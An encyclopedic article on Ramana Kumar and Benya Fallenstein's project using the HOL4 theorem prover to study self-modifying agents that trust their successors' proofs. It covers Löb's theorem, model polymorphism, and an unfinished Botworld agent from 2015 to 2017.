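# Applying formal verification to reflective reasoning: Ramana Kumar's project on self-modifying agents, 2015 to 2026

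## The problem and the grant, up to 2015

*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* was a research project on computer agents that use formal proof to decide whether to replace themselves with a new version. Ramana Kumar, who was finishing a doctorate in computer science at the University of Cambridge, was its principal investigator. Benya Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, collaborated on it. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which funds work on the risks of advanced technology, recommended $36,750 for the project.

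The money came from FLI's first grant competition on AI safety. In *And the winners are…* (2015), Tegmark announced that FLI had picked 37 teams from almost 300 proposals and planned to give them about $7 million over three years, funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Kumar's share was roughly 0.5%. MIRI's own research programme won $250,000 in the same round. In *Grants and fundraisers* (2015), MIRI described Kumar's smaller award as money "to study self-reference in the HOL theorem prover".

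The proposal, which the Future of Life Institute published on its page *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, had two aims. The first was to build toy agents that use several recent partial solutions to a problem about agents that trust their own replacements. These solutions existed only as pen-and-paper proofs, and Kumar wanted to learn where the difficulties lie. The second was to stimulate work on better tools, because the proof software of the time gave too little support for self-referential reasoning. In slides with the same title, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) later restated the first aim as two questions, whether all the details work out and how hard it is to make them do so.

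### Theorem provers and Kumar's earlier work

A theorem prover is software in which people write proofs that a computer checks. In the kind Kumar used, every proof has to pass through a small program called the kernel, which implements the basic inference rules of one logic. Programmers can make the automation around the kernel as elaborate as they like, because a bug there may make a proof fail but should not allow a false theorem to be accepted. Kumar worked in higher-order logic (HOL), which has variables for functions and properties as well as for individual objects. Mike Gordon, Kumar's doctoral supervisor, first implemented HOL for machine proof, and HOL4 is one of the theorem provers for it.

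A proof system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, because a system can contain a false axiom about numbers and still be consistent. An agent that acts on proofs needs soundness, at least for the statements it acts on, because a consistent but unsound system could prove that a harmful action is harmless.

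Kumar submitted the dissertation *Self-compilation and self-verification* (Kumar, 2016) in May 2015, two months before the award. It is about what one still has to trust after verifying a program. A proof about an algorithm guarantees nothing about the machine code that runs unless the compiler is correct, and the proof is only as reliable as the theorem prover that checked it. To address the compiler problem, Kumar and several colleagues used CakeML, a programming language modelled on Standard ML. They proved its compiler correct in HOL4 and then compiled it with itself inside the theorem prover. By the time of the dissertation, the CakeML code base had grown to roughly 100,000 lines. For theorem provers, Kumar proposed self-verification as a benchmark. A prover should be able to verify its own implementation, much as a good compiler can compile itself.

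The work on the second worry mattered most for the grant. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues defined HOL inside HOL by representing its formulas as data, writing down its inference rules, and giving the formulas a meaning in set theory. They then proved in HOL4 that the rules are sound, meaning that any formula provable from some axioms is true in every model of those axioms, that is, in every mathematical structure where the axioms hold. The theorem leaves open whether HOL's own axioms have a model. A proof in HOL that they do would also prove HOL's consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. They did prove the consistency of HOL without its axiom of infinity, which they took as fairly convincing evidence that they had captured the semantics correctly.

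So Kumar started the project with a machine-checked definition, written in a theorem prover, of what it means for that prover's own logic to prove something. An agent that reasons about its successor's proofs needs such a definition.

### Vingean reflection

An agent that improves itself, by rewriting its code or by building a replacement, has to judge the new version before switching it on. It cannot do this by predicting everything the new version will do, because if it could, the new version would be no smarter. MIRI's researchers called this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who had written about how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent whose actions one cannot fully predict.

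Arbital's *Vingean reflection* notes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know what moves it would make against Garry Kasparov. They did know how it searched through possible games, which gave them good grounds to believe that its moves would be aimed at winning. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compared a military drone with an artificial general. Existing verification techniques might show that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general running a whole war has far more room to devise strategies that nobody listed in advance.

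Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the formal problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", named after repeating floor tiles because each agent builds a successor very similar to itself. Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed later work on the problem in "Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents", which MIRI released in January 2015. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they studied proof-based agents because they considered formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning. Their more practical reason was that engineers already use formal logic when they want extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software, and an agent might do the same before making a dangerous change to itself.

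### The argument that a successor is safe

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) examined the difficulty using a simple agent design. An untrusted part of the agent proposes an action, along with a proof that the action is at least as good as some default. A simple, trusted part checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the default. All the proofs are in one fixed formal system, T.

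An action is safe if it is at least as good as the default. A human designer can approve of this agent because everything it does is either the default or something T proves to be safe, and the designer believes that what T proves is true. If the agent considers building a successor with the same design, it should be able to approve of the successor for the same reasons.

1. From the successor's source code, the agent proves that every action the successor takes will be either the default or an action that the successor has proved safe.
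2. The default is safe by definition.
3. If the successor has proved an action safe, then the action is safe.
4. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

If the successor's default is also no worse than the agent's own, building the successor is a safe action. The first line satisfies the Vingean principle because it is a general statement about all the successor's actions and doesn't predict any of them.

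The argument fails at the third line. Let □φ mean "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. If the successor also uses T, the agent can get from "the successor proved it safe" to "it is safe" only if it can prove □φ → φ in T, with "action *a* is safe" as φ, for every action *a* that the successor might take. A statement of this form is called a reflection principle, and it resembles ordinary confidence in one's own reasoning. But by a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove □φ → φ only if it can prove φ itself, so T would have to prove that every action the successor might take is safe.

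### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem holds for any system T strong enough to reason about its own proofs, which takes only a modest amount of arithmetic:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can vouch for its own proofs of φ only where it already proves φ.

The proof rests on a few standard facts. Whenever T proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. T proves that provability carries across implications, so that □(α → β) gives □α → □β. And T proves □α → □□α. Finally, a general technique for building self-referential sentences, the diagonal lemma, supplies a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose now that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

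1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), from the way ψ was built.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), because line 1 is provable and provability carries across implications.
3. □ψ → □φ, because □ψ already gives □□ψ.
4. □ψ → φ, from line 3 and the assumption □φ → φ.
5. ψ, because line 4 is precisely the statement to which ψ is equivalent.
6. □ψ, because T has just proved ψ.
7. φ, from lines 4 and 6.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0 = 1. In that case, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proves this, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

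*Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach 2026) gives a shorter proof that a system with the reflection principle for every φ is inconsistent. The proof uses a sentence γ equivalent to "γ is not provable". If γ were provable, it would be false by construction and true by reflection, so the system proves that γ is not provable. Since this is equivalent to γ, the system also proves γ, and therefore proves that γ is provable, which is a contradiction. The argument is closely related to the liar paradox, to which Kumar's proposal compared the whole problem.

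The agent does not know which action its successor will take, so it needs the reflection principle for all possible actions at once. If T had this principle, then by Löb's theorem it would already prove that every possible action is safe, including the most destructive. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this would make the default policy the worst possible one. If T is instead a standard system generally believed to be consistent, such as the ZFC axioms for set theory, it lacks the reflection principle and the argument stops at its third line. The agent then cannot justify even an obviously harmless rewrite of itself, because it cannot prove that the successor is safe, even if it is. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

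Adding the missing principle to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent, which can cause an agent that relies on it to fail at its goal. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice again with its code unchanged. It reasons that waiting is fine because its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. A good way round the Löbian obstacle has to let an agent trust its successors without bringing this behaviour back.

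### Descending trust

The simplest repair gives each successor a weaker proof system than that of the agent that built it. The weakest system, T₁, is ZFC. T₂ adds to T₁, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T₁ proves φ, then φ". T₃ adds to T₂, for every φ, the axiom "if T₂ proves φ, then φ". In this limited sense, an agent using T₃ can trust a successor using T₂, which can trust a successor using T₁. No system in the chain has such axioms about its own proofs, so Löb's theorem does not make any of them inconsistent.

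Suppose the first agent works in T₃ and considers building a successor that accepts only proofs in T₂. It shows from the successor's code that the successor will take either the default or an action with a T₂ proof of safety. The extra axioms of T₃ then let it conclude that the action is safe, so it builds the successor. The successor can use the same argument to build a third agent that accepts only proofs in T₁. The first agent doesn't have to examine the third, because building it is just another action for which the successor must have a T₂ proof. The third agent can still take ordinary actions that T₁ proves safe. But it has no axiom that lets it trust proofs in T₁, or in any theory at least as strong, so it cannot use the argument to approve a successor that reasons as well as it does.

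A longer chain only delays this. Fallenstein and Soares count seven rewrites for an agent that starts seven levels above ZFC, and Kumar and Fallenstein draw the chain from T₁₀₀ downwards. To show that all the systems in the chain are consistent, one also assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a model of set theory. ZFC cannot prove that there is such a cardinal. Perhaps worse for an agent that is supposed to improve, each successor can prove less than its maker could. For example, T₂ proves that T₁ is consistent, which T₁ itself does not prove.

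An endless descending chain of systems would avoid the countdown, and in 2013 MIRI's researchers looked for one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had an endless sequence of consistent systems, each proving the next one sound, but the systems were unsound. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, reported a construction, worked out with Paul Christiano, in which every system is sound. Each system proves the next one sound only for statements that a checkable condition holds at every step. One example, if the environment is computable, is the statement that for every *t*, the AI does not destroy the world up to time *t*. Some restriction is unavoidable if a computer program can list the systems. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from the theorem that no program can list an endless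 sequence of systems in which each is 2-consistent and proves that the next is too. 2-consistency is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness.

Fallenstein and Soares thought this construction more promising than the finite chain, but still called a fully satisfying solution an open problem. Kumar and Fallenstein chose to implement a different partial solution, Fallenstein's model polymorphism. In this approach, every successor meets the same proof requirement, and a variable represents the strength of the assumption behind that requirement.

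## A reflection principle built in HOL4, 2015

Using model polymorphism in a theorem prover first requires a way to get from "HOL proves φ" to φ. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built one for HOL4 in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, assuming that a sufficiently large infinite type exists. Their software takes a statement φ and makes HOL4 prove "if φ is provable in HOL, then φ". Each run produces a theorem about one φ, so the result is a family of machine-checked reflection principles, not a proof of Löb's theorem or a verified agent.

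*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* was presented at a conference on interactive theorem proving in Nanjing in late August 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, most funded projects were to start by September, so the paper came out just as the grant began. The paper's acknowledgements do not mention the grant, but the build instructions for its code, *hol-reflection*, credit it by number.

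### Inner and outer HOL

The construction involves two copies of the same logic. Outer HOL is the logic of HOL4, in which Fallenstein and Kumar proved their theorems. Inner HOL is the copy that Kumar and colleagues had defined inside outer HOL, where every formula is a piece of data. In outer HOL, Suc x is a number, the successor of x. Its inner counterpart, written ⌜Suc x⌝, is a tree with a node for applying a function and two leaves, one for the constant Suc and one for the variable x. It is easy to turn outer terms into such trees, but hard to show that a tree means the same as the term it came from.

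Inner HOL gets its meaning from set theory. Each type, such as the Booleans or the natural numbers, stands for a non-empty set, and each term stands for an element of the set for its type. Kumar and colleagues left the universe of sets open by using a type variable µ, a placeholder for any type of outer HOL, and assumed that some membership relation on µ obeys the usual axioms of set theory. An interpretation specifies what the types and constants of inner HOL stand for, and a model is an interpretation that makes inner HOL's axioms true.

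With these definitions, the argument for reflection is short. Suppose inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝. By the soundness theorem of Kumar and colleagues, ⌜φ⌝ is true in every model. If ⌜φ⌝ means the same in one of those models as φ does in outer HOL, then φ is true in outer HOL too. Most of the paper's work is building that model, which Fallenstein and Kumar call reflective.

### From Suc x to a certificate theorem

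Fallenstein and Kumar began with a function, `to_inner`, that copies values of outer HOL into the universe of sets. For the natural numbers, it pairs each number with a different element of some set in µ, with no elements left over. Any such pairing works, so they used HOL's choice operator, which picks an arbitrary object with a given property, to select one. Booleans and functions need separate treatment because inner HOL's semantics already represents Booleans by a particular two-element set and functions by sets of pairs.

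The function cannot copy everything. If the universe contained a set with as many elements as µ, it would also contain that set's power set, which would have more elements than µ, and this is impossible. So the software cannot handle µ or any type that depends on it, and this restriction causes problems later.

For nearly every other term, the software produces what the paper calls a certificate theorem. For Suc x, the conclusion of the theorem is:

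meaning of ⌜Suc x⌝ = `to_inner` (Suc x)

On the left is the set that inner HOL's semantics assigns to the tree. On the right is the copy of the actual outer value. If x is 4, both sides are the element that stands for 5. The software builds the theorem from the leaves of the tree upward:

1. At the leaf for Suc, it adds the assumption that the interpretation maps the inner constant to a copy of the outer successor function.
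2. At the leaf for x, it adds the assumption that the inner variable stands for the copy of the outer x.
3. At the node that joins them, it applies a general theorem. If one tree means the copy of a function f and another means the copy of a value x, then the tree for "f applied to x" means the copy of f x.

A similar theorem covers terms that define a function, and the software can use the two theorems to work through a term of any size. The list of assumptions grows as it does so. Besides the two assumptions about Suc and x, the theorem for Suc x assumes that the set-theory axioms hold, that the natural numbers fit into some set in the universe, and that inner HOL has a type of numbers and a constant Suc with the right type.

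### Replaying the definitions

The software removes most of these assumptions by building a model in which they are true. Like almost everything in HOL4, Suc comes from a definition added to a small base. HOL4 does not normally keep a list of those definitions within its theorems, so the user has to supply it, with some help from the tools. The software repeats the definitions in inner HOL, starts from a model of the base, and adjusts that model for each definition so that the new constant stands for the copy of its outer counterpart.

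After each adjustment, the software has to prove that the result is still a model, which means that the axiom introduced by the definition is true in it. The axiom already holds in outer HOL, and one of the software's own certificate theorems shows that the inner version has the same meaning, so the inner version is also true. The method covers only definitions, not axioms that a user has added by hand, since nothing guarantees that those are sound.

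Types work in much the same way. HOL defines each new type as a part of an older one, so if the older type fits into the universe of sets, the new one does too. Tracing the definitions back leaves such assumptions only for any type variables in the original term and for HOL's basic infinite type, the type of individuals.

According to MIRI's *New paper*, the most important difficulty that the earlier theory had not revealed came from polymorphism, the feature of HOL that lets one constant work at many types. A function that reverses lists, for example, has a version for lists of numbers, another for lists of Booleans, and infinitely many others. Adjusting the model for all of them would never finish, so the software adjusts it only for the finitely many versions that occur in the term at hand. If `to_inner` sent two different types to the same set, the interpretation could not distinguish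 a constant's versions for those types. Fallenstein and Kumar avoided this by tagging every copied value with its type.

The automation came to about 1,800 lines of ML, the language family HOL4 is written in, along with about 1,000 lines of proof script about the adjusted models.

### The price of the first principle

One assumption remains, that a suitable universe of sets exists, and programming cannot remove it. Kumar and colleagues had shown that the natural numbers satisfy all the axioms for such a universe except infinity, if n counts as a member of m whenever the nth binary digit of m is 1. But every set in this universe is finite, and HOL needs an infinite one. A universe that also satisfies the axiom of infinity gives a model of all of HOL, so by Gödel's theorem a consistent HOL cannot prove that such a universe exists.

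Fallenstein and Kumar replaced the list of axioms with an assumption that set theorists have studied for a long time, that µ is as large as a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Such a cardinal meets three conditions:

- It is uncountable.
- It is larger than the power set of any smaller set.
- One cannot reach it by joining together fewer than that many smaller sets.

They wrote these conditions in HOL4 and proved that any type of this size has a membership relation that satisfies all the axioms. The assumption is stronger than HOL needs, but they used it to build confidence in their own version of the axioms by deriving it from a standard one.

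The type of individuals must also be smaller than µ, so that it fits inside the universe as a set. The first reflection principle is then:

If µ is strongly inaccessible and larger than the type of individuals, and inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then φ.

The software can prove this for any φ that does not mention µ, even a false one. For a false φ, the theorem amounts to the claim that inner HOL does not prove ⌜φ⌝. If φ is a contradiction, that claim is the consistency of HOL. This does not contradict Gödel's or Löb's theorem, because the result depends on an assumption that HOL cannot prove.

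The designers of a self-modifying system do not know in advance which replacement somebody will propose, so Fallenstein and Kumar extended the principle to statements with a variable v for a natural number, which can encode a program. A single theorem then establishes, for every v, that if inner HOL proves the statement for that particular number, the statement is true of it.

### Why it works only once

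Suppose an agent uses this principle to trust its successor's proofs. The successor will want to trust its own successor's proofs, so the first agent has to reason about a proof that itself uses reflection. But the principle covers only proofs from the ordinary axioms of HOL, which do not include the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, so the first agent can use that assumption but its successor cannot.

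One remedy is to put the assumption into the statement, so that φ becomes "if ν is strongly inaccessible, then ψ", where ν is a different type variable from µ. If φ mentions µ instead, the software produces a theorem with the impossible assumption that µ is smaller than µ. With ν, the theorem makes sense, but justifying proofs that assume one inaccessible cardinal inside requires two outside, one larger than the other. Each further level of trust requires another cardinal, and Gödel's theorem makes some such gap unavoidable.

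Logicians had encountered the same regress long before. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied sequences of theories in which each theory adds reflection for the earlier ones. In 1990, Stuart Allen and colleagues gave the theorem prover Nuprl a reflection rule with numbered levels, where a proof at one level could use the rule only at lower levels. The number in such schemes goes down at every step, as in descending trust.

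### A self-replacing operating system

Fallenstein and Kumar explain the method with the example of an operating system that must always satisfy a safety property, such as never overwriting a certain file. The system includes an updater that can replace the whole system with a new version.

Its designers could insist that the updater never change. The updater would then require a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and would check that the new version contains either the same updater and proof checker or no updater. The designers would have to establish once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the statements they prove are true. The first reflection principle is enough for this, since the same verified updater handles every later replacement.

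If new versions may instead bring a new updater, the current updater requires a proof that the new version is safe, including whatever its own updater might install. If later versions may also bring new updaters, the proof about a new version must itself use reflection. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore interpret Safe t v as "version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates". Safe 0 v concerns only v's own behaviour before any update. Safe (t + 1) v holds if Safe 0 v holds and every version that v can install satisfies Safe t.

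The second ingredient, LCA t, is a large-cardinal assumption that gets stronger as t increases. LCA 0 holds if µ is at least as large as the type of individuals. LCA (t + 1) holds if µ is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset for which LCA t holds. So LCA 2 requires two strongly inaccessible cardinals of different sizes, both larger than the type of individuals.

For any fixed number t, the earlier construction already shows that if inner HOL proves "LCA t implies φ", then LCA (t + 1) implies φ. With fixed numbers, though, this is still descending trust. The final theorem in the paper makes t a variable. For every version v:

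If inner HOL proves "for all t, LCA t implies Safe t v", then for all t, LCA (t + 1) implies Safe t v.

The proof uses a potentially different model for each t, which is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from. LCA (t + 1) provides a universe of sets with a smaller part for which LCA t holds. Because this part is smaller than the universe, it corresponds to a set in it, and the inner copy of µ can stand for that set. This makes LCA t true in the model. By soundness, "LCA t implies Safe t v" is also true in the model, so Safe t v is true there. Because the inner and outer meanings match, Safe t v also holds in outer HOL.

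### Two replacements

An original system v₀ may replace itself with v₁, which may replace itself with v₂. Each updater installs a version v only if given a HOL proof that, for all t, LCA t implies Safe t v. The designers of v₀ assume LCA 2 and want to know that the system stays safe through two updates, written Safe 2 v₀.

1. The designers verify v₀'s own behaviour, which gives them Safe 0 v₀. For Safe 2 v₀ they still need Safe 1 v₁, whatever v₁ turns out to be.
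2. Because v₀ installs v₁ only with the required proof, they can apply the final theorem with t = 1. It gives "LCA 2 implies Safe 1 v₁". They have assumed LCA 2, so Safe 1 v₁ follows.
3. Whoever wrote the proof about v₁ had to cover the case t = 1, where the aim is Safe 1 v₁ and the available assumption is LCA 1. After verifying v₁'s own behaviour, this person needed Safe 0 v₂ for every v₂ that v₁ could install. The same theorem, used inside inner HOL with t = 0, gives "LCA 1 implies Safe 0 v₂", and LCA 1 is available.
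4. The proof about v₂ has to cover t = 0, where the aim is Safe 0 v₂ and the assumption is LCA 0. This concerns only what v₂ does before anyone replaces it, so the case needs no reflection.

Each use of the theorem raises the assumption by one, from LCA t to LCA (t + 1). Each replacement also uses up one update, so designers who want Safe (t + 1) for the current version need only Safe t for the next. The two changes cancel, so the statement the designers can prove about v₀, that LCA t implies Safe t v₀ for all t, has the same form as the one v₀ requires of v₁.

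So v₂ does not have to be the last version. To cover three replacements, the designers set t = 3 in the same proof and assume LCA 3. Every version works in ordinary HOL with the same requirement, unlike the successors in the descending chain that Fallenstein and Soares described.

In their 2017 slides, Kumar and Fallenstein gave a shorter statement of the idea that leaves out the set theory. Let T be a proof system whose language contains a constant κ for some unspecified natural number. T then has this principle:

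If 0 < κ and T proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

For the safety argument, φ is "the action is safe for every number of steps up to κ". Löb's theorem does not block the argument, because the conclusion covers one step fewer than the statement T proved and is therefore weaker. If φ does not mention κ, the replacement leaves it unchanged, but the principle still depends on 0 < κ, which T cannot prove. In the HOL4 version, the number of nested inaccessible cardinals takes the place of κ.

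*The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), an article based on an interview with Kumar, describes the requirement as a proof that an action is safe for an arbitrary number of steps. This is correct but omits a condition, since the proof establishes safety for t steps only if LCA t holds.

### The remaining assumption and the missing system

To conclude that v₀ is safe for every number of updates, the designers have to assume LCA t for every t. HOL cannot prove this, so it remains an assumption of the final result. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that ZFC and a Mahlo cardinal are enough to construct a model of HOL in which the assumption is true. A Mahlo cardinal κ is strongly inaccessible and has κ many strongly inaccessible cardinals below it, among other properties. The argument needs only a strongly inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many smaller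 ones below it, which is a much weaker assumption. Set theorists often work with Mahlo cardinals, and a reader who accepts them has no further reason to doubt LCA t for every t. Somebody who trusts only ZFC gets no guarantee from the theorem, even for a single update, because ZFC does not prove that any strongly inaccessible cardinal exists.

The operating system itself is only an illustration. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) quotes an external reviewer who noted that Fallenstein and Kumar's paper has no case study of a self-updating program and that the method might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had defined what counts as a proof in HOL but apparently had no program inside HOL that checks one, which any updater of this kind would need. Soares agreed with the reviewer's overview.

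Kumar and colleagues had already built much of what a checker needs. They had written the kernel of HOL Light, a close relative of HOL4, as functions in HOL, proved that these functions follow the inference rules, and derived a CakeML program from the functions. The reflection paper does not connect that program to an updater. MIRI announced that Fallenstein and Kumar planned to work next on the toy agents that Kumar had proposed to FLI.

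## The attempt to build a self-modifying agent, 2016 to 2017

The external reviewer who found no case study in Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, and no proof-checking program inside HOL, otherwise thought highly of it. The review appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which the funder compiled while deciding on a grant to MIRI. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had shown a system that supports an arbitrarily deep tower of reflection in a general-purpose logic for machine proof. Such a system lets one reason about a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on. Bruno Barras had already used inaccessible cardinals for a similar purpose in the theorem prover Coq. The reviewer thought the paper's new steps were the connection to self-updating software and the working machinery.

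The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could start a project like this immediately, because few people are good enough at both metamathematics and building software. One of them could probably finish the implementation in well under a year of full-time work. The reviewer called the project high-risk and high-reward because the method was still untried in practice. The reviewer thought the next step should be a case study of one specific software system, with a benefit that expert developers could understand even if they had never used a theorem prover.

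Kumar was already leading a follow-on project with FLI's support. In September 2016, Soares described it as "slow going" because of rough edges in HOL. The project had run into many practical problems, some of which required further development of HOL itself. Kumar was relatively well placed to do this because he was a major contributor to HOL.

### Botworld

Kumar and Fallenstein chose a robot in Botworld, a simulated world, as their case study. They set out to construct an agent that can turn itself into a provably safe agent of the same overall design. They left open what "safe" should mean. One example in their January 2017 slides is that a certain robot does not get destroyed, perhaps with a minimum utility that the agent can raise over time.

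Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells whose contents change in steps according to fixed rules. Robots in the cells can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram other robots. According to MIRI's *Botworld*, the institute's researchers developed the automaton as a concrete setting for studying self-modifying agents that are part of their own environment.

In the more usual model of an agent, the agent is outside the environment. It has a fixed policy π, which takes the history of observations and actions and returns the next action. Nothing that happens in the environment can alter π. For an agent that can rewrite itself, Kumar and Fallenstein used a different equation:

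πₙ(oₙ) = (aₙ₊₁, πₙ₊₁)

At step n, the current policy πₙ receives an observation oₙ and returns an action and the policy that will run at the next step. An agent that never changes always returns its own policy, while one that builds a successor returns a different policy.

MIRI's original Botworld is a Haskell program. To prove theorems about it, Kumar and Fallenstein defined it again in HOL. The central definition is a function `step`, which takes a complete state of the world and returns the next state. The robots' policies are CakeML programs. CakeML already had an exact definition in HOL, so one can also prove theorems about what a policy will do.

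To choose between two actions, an agent must work out what would happen after each. The function `step` cannot be used directly for this, because the state includes the agent's own program and so already determines which action the agent will take. Kumar and Fallenstein therefore added a state with a hole, which leaves out the agent's choice. A second function, `steph`, takes such a state and a proposed action to put in the hole, and returns either the resulting observation and state or no result. The agent can compare two actions by filling the same hole with each in turn.

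### The suggester-verifier program

The agent's design is the one Fallenstein and Soares had described, with an untrusted suggester that proposes actions and a simple, trusted verifier. In the version that Kumar and Fallenstein presented in spring 2017, the program takes three inputs: a default policy, a suggester σ and the current observation. It then does the following:

1. It runs the default policy, which returns a next policy π and an action a.
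2. It gives the suggester the observation, π and a. The suggester returns an alternative policy π′, an alternative action a′ and a theorem.
3. It checks that the theorem has the correct form.
4. If the check succeeds, it outputs π′ and a′. Otherwise it outputs π and a.

The theorem has to establish this inequality:

u(h(π′, a′)) ≥ u(h(π, a))

Here h is the outcome in the world once a given policy and action fill the hole, and u is its utility. The suggestion must therefore be at least as good as the default.

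The third step is short, probably because every theorem in a HOL prover has already passed through the kernel. The verifier then needs to check only what the theorem states, not how the suggester proved it. This includes checking that the theorem is about this default and this suggestion, since a true theorem about another pair of actions would be no use.

Because π′ can be any policy, it can be another suggester-verifier program with a better suggester. The agent replaces itself by returning that program. To prove the inequality, the old suggester has to show that anything the new one proves safe is in fact safe, which is where the Löbian obstacle appears. Kumar and Fallenstein planned to overcome it with model polymorphism, using the method from their 2015 paper.

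### Progress by January 2017

By then, Kumar had moved to Data61, part of the Australian research agency CSIRO. He and Fallenstein presented their progress in January 2017 at a conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, and in March at a conference on AI and theorem proving in Obergurgl, Austria. The January slides mark two components as work in progress and one proof as partial, and list the rest without qualification.

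| Component | Purpose | State in January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| CakeML | Language for the robots' policies, with a verified compiler | Done |
| Translator from HOL to CakeML | Turns functions in HOL into programs, with a proof that they agree | Done |
| Candle | Theorem prover for the agent's own proofs | In progress |
| Translator from HOL to Candle | Carries material from HOL into Candle's logic, with proofs | Done |
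| Model polymorphism library | Justifies trust in a successor's proofs | In progress |
| Botworld in HOL | Defines the world and its rules | Done |
| Suggester-verifier design | Specifies how the agent chooses | Done |
| Correctness proof for the suggester-verifier | Shows that the program follows its design | Partial |

The three unfinished items were essential to the agent. Candle was to be the executable proof checker that the external reviewer had found missing. The library was to let the agent infer "this is safe" from "my successor proved this safe". The safety argument also requires a complete correctness proof, which would show that a successor of this design only ever takes the default action or one it has proved safe. Kumar and Fallenstein put their code online in a repository named Botworld.HOL, but they did not yet have a robot that could carry out the task.

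### Running a program supplied as data

One difficulty was running the suggester, which is an input to the program, so the program has to execute code it receives as data. Many programming languages have an operation for this, usually named `eval`, but CakeML had no verified version. Kumar and Fallenstein described giving such an operation a formal semantics and a verified implementation as "ongoing research".

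They worked around this by splicing the suggester's code into the suggester-verifier program, which produces an ordinary CakeML program that needs no `eval`. However, each suggester then produces a different combined program, so a general correctness proof has to cover all of them. The proof also has to show that the untrusted suggester code cannot interfere with the verifier, even though both are in the same program.

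The problem is more serious for a self-modifying agent than for most software. A robot in Botworld can receive a new policy during the game, and that policy may contain a suggester that did not exist when the game began. An `eval` operation with precise semantics would let one theorem about the verifier apply to every suggester the robot might later receive.

### Too many definitions

The second difficulty was the size of the theorem that the suggester has to prove. The inequality contains the utility function u and the future h. The future depends on Botworld's rules, so the agent's logic needs an internal copy of Botworld. Since the robots run CakeML, this presumably includes the rules for how CakeML programs behave. The logic also needs a definition of utility for Botworld games and all the machinery for model polymorphism. All of this has to be defined in the copy of HOL that Candle uses.

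The reflection library from 2015 handled this poorly. It has to replay each definition in inner HOL, and doubling the number of definitions more than doubled its running time. This matters little for a small example such as the successor function on numbers, but an entire simulated world has far more definitions. The external reviewer had warned about this kind of trouble at scale.

Kumar and Fallenstein started on an alternative library that treats as many definitions as possible as axioms. This should avoid much of the work of replaying definitions. But axioms, unlike definitions, are not guaranteed to be sound, so the reason for trusting them has to come from somewhere else, such as the fact that the same definitions already exist in outer HOL.

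They also worked on automating quotation, which turns a statement at one level into data at the next. The designers prove theorems about the agent in HOL4, and the agent proves theorems about its successor in Candle's logic. Since the successor also acts on proofs, the agent's theorems have to describe proofs in another copy of that logic. Translating between these levels by hand would be slow and easy to get wrong. In January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein described the new library and the quotation tools as partial progress.

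### The estimate and the change of aim

Kumar still thought it looked possible to build a self-improving Botworld agent, but with more effort than anticipated. He estimated that it would take four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had already gone into the prerequisites. The FLI grant comes to about $9,200 per person-year of that estimate, so it could not have paid for the work. By comparison, the external reviewer thought the 2015 library had taken less than a year of combined work.

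The slides from both conferences contrast the "proposed project", which was to build the agent, with the "eventual project". In January, Kumar and Fallenstein described the eventual project as assessing how far theorem-proving technology was from implementing reflective reasoning, and advancing it. This was partly a change of emphasis, because the original proposal had already included both aims. The plan then was to achieve them by building a working toy agent, but by 2017 the obstacles to building one were the main result.

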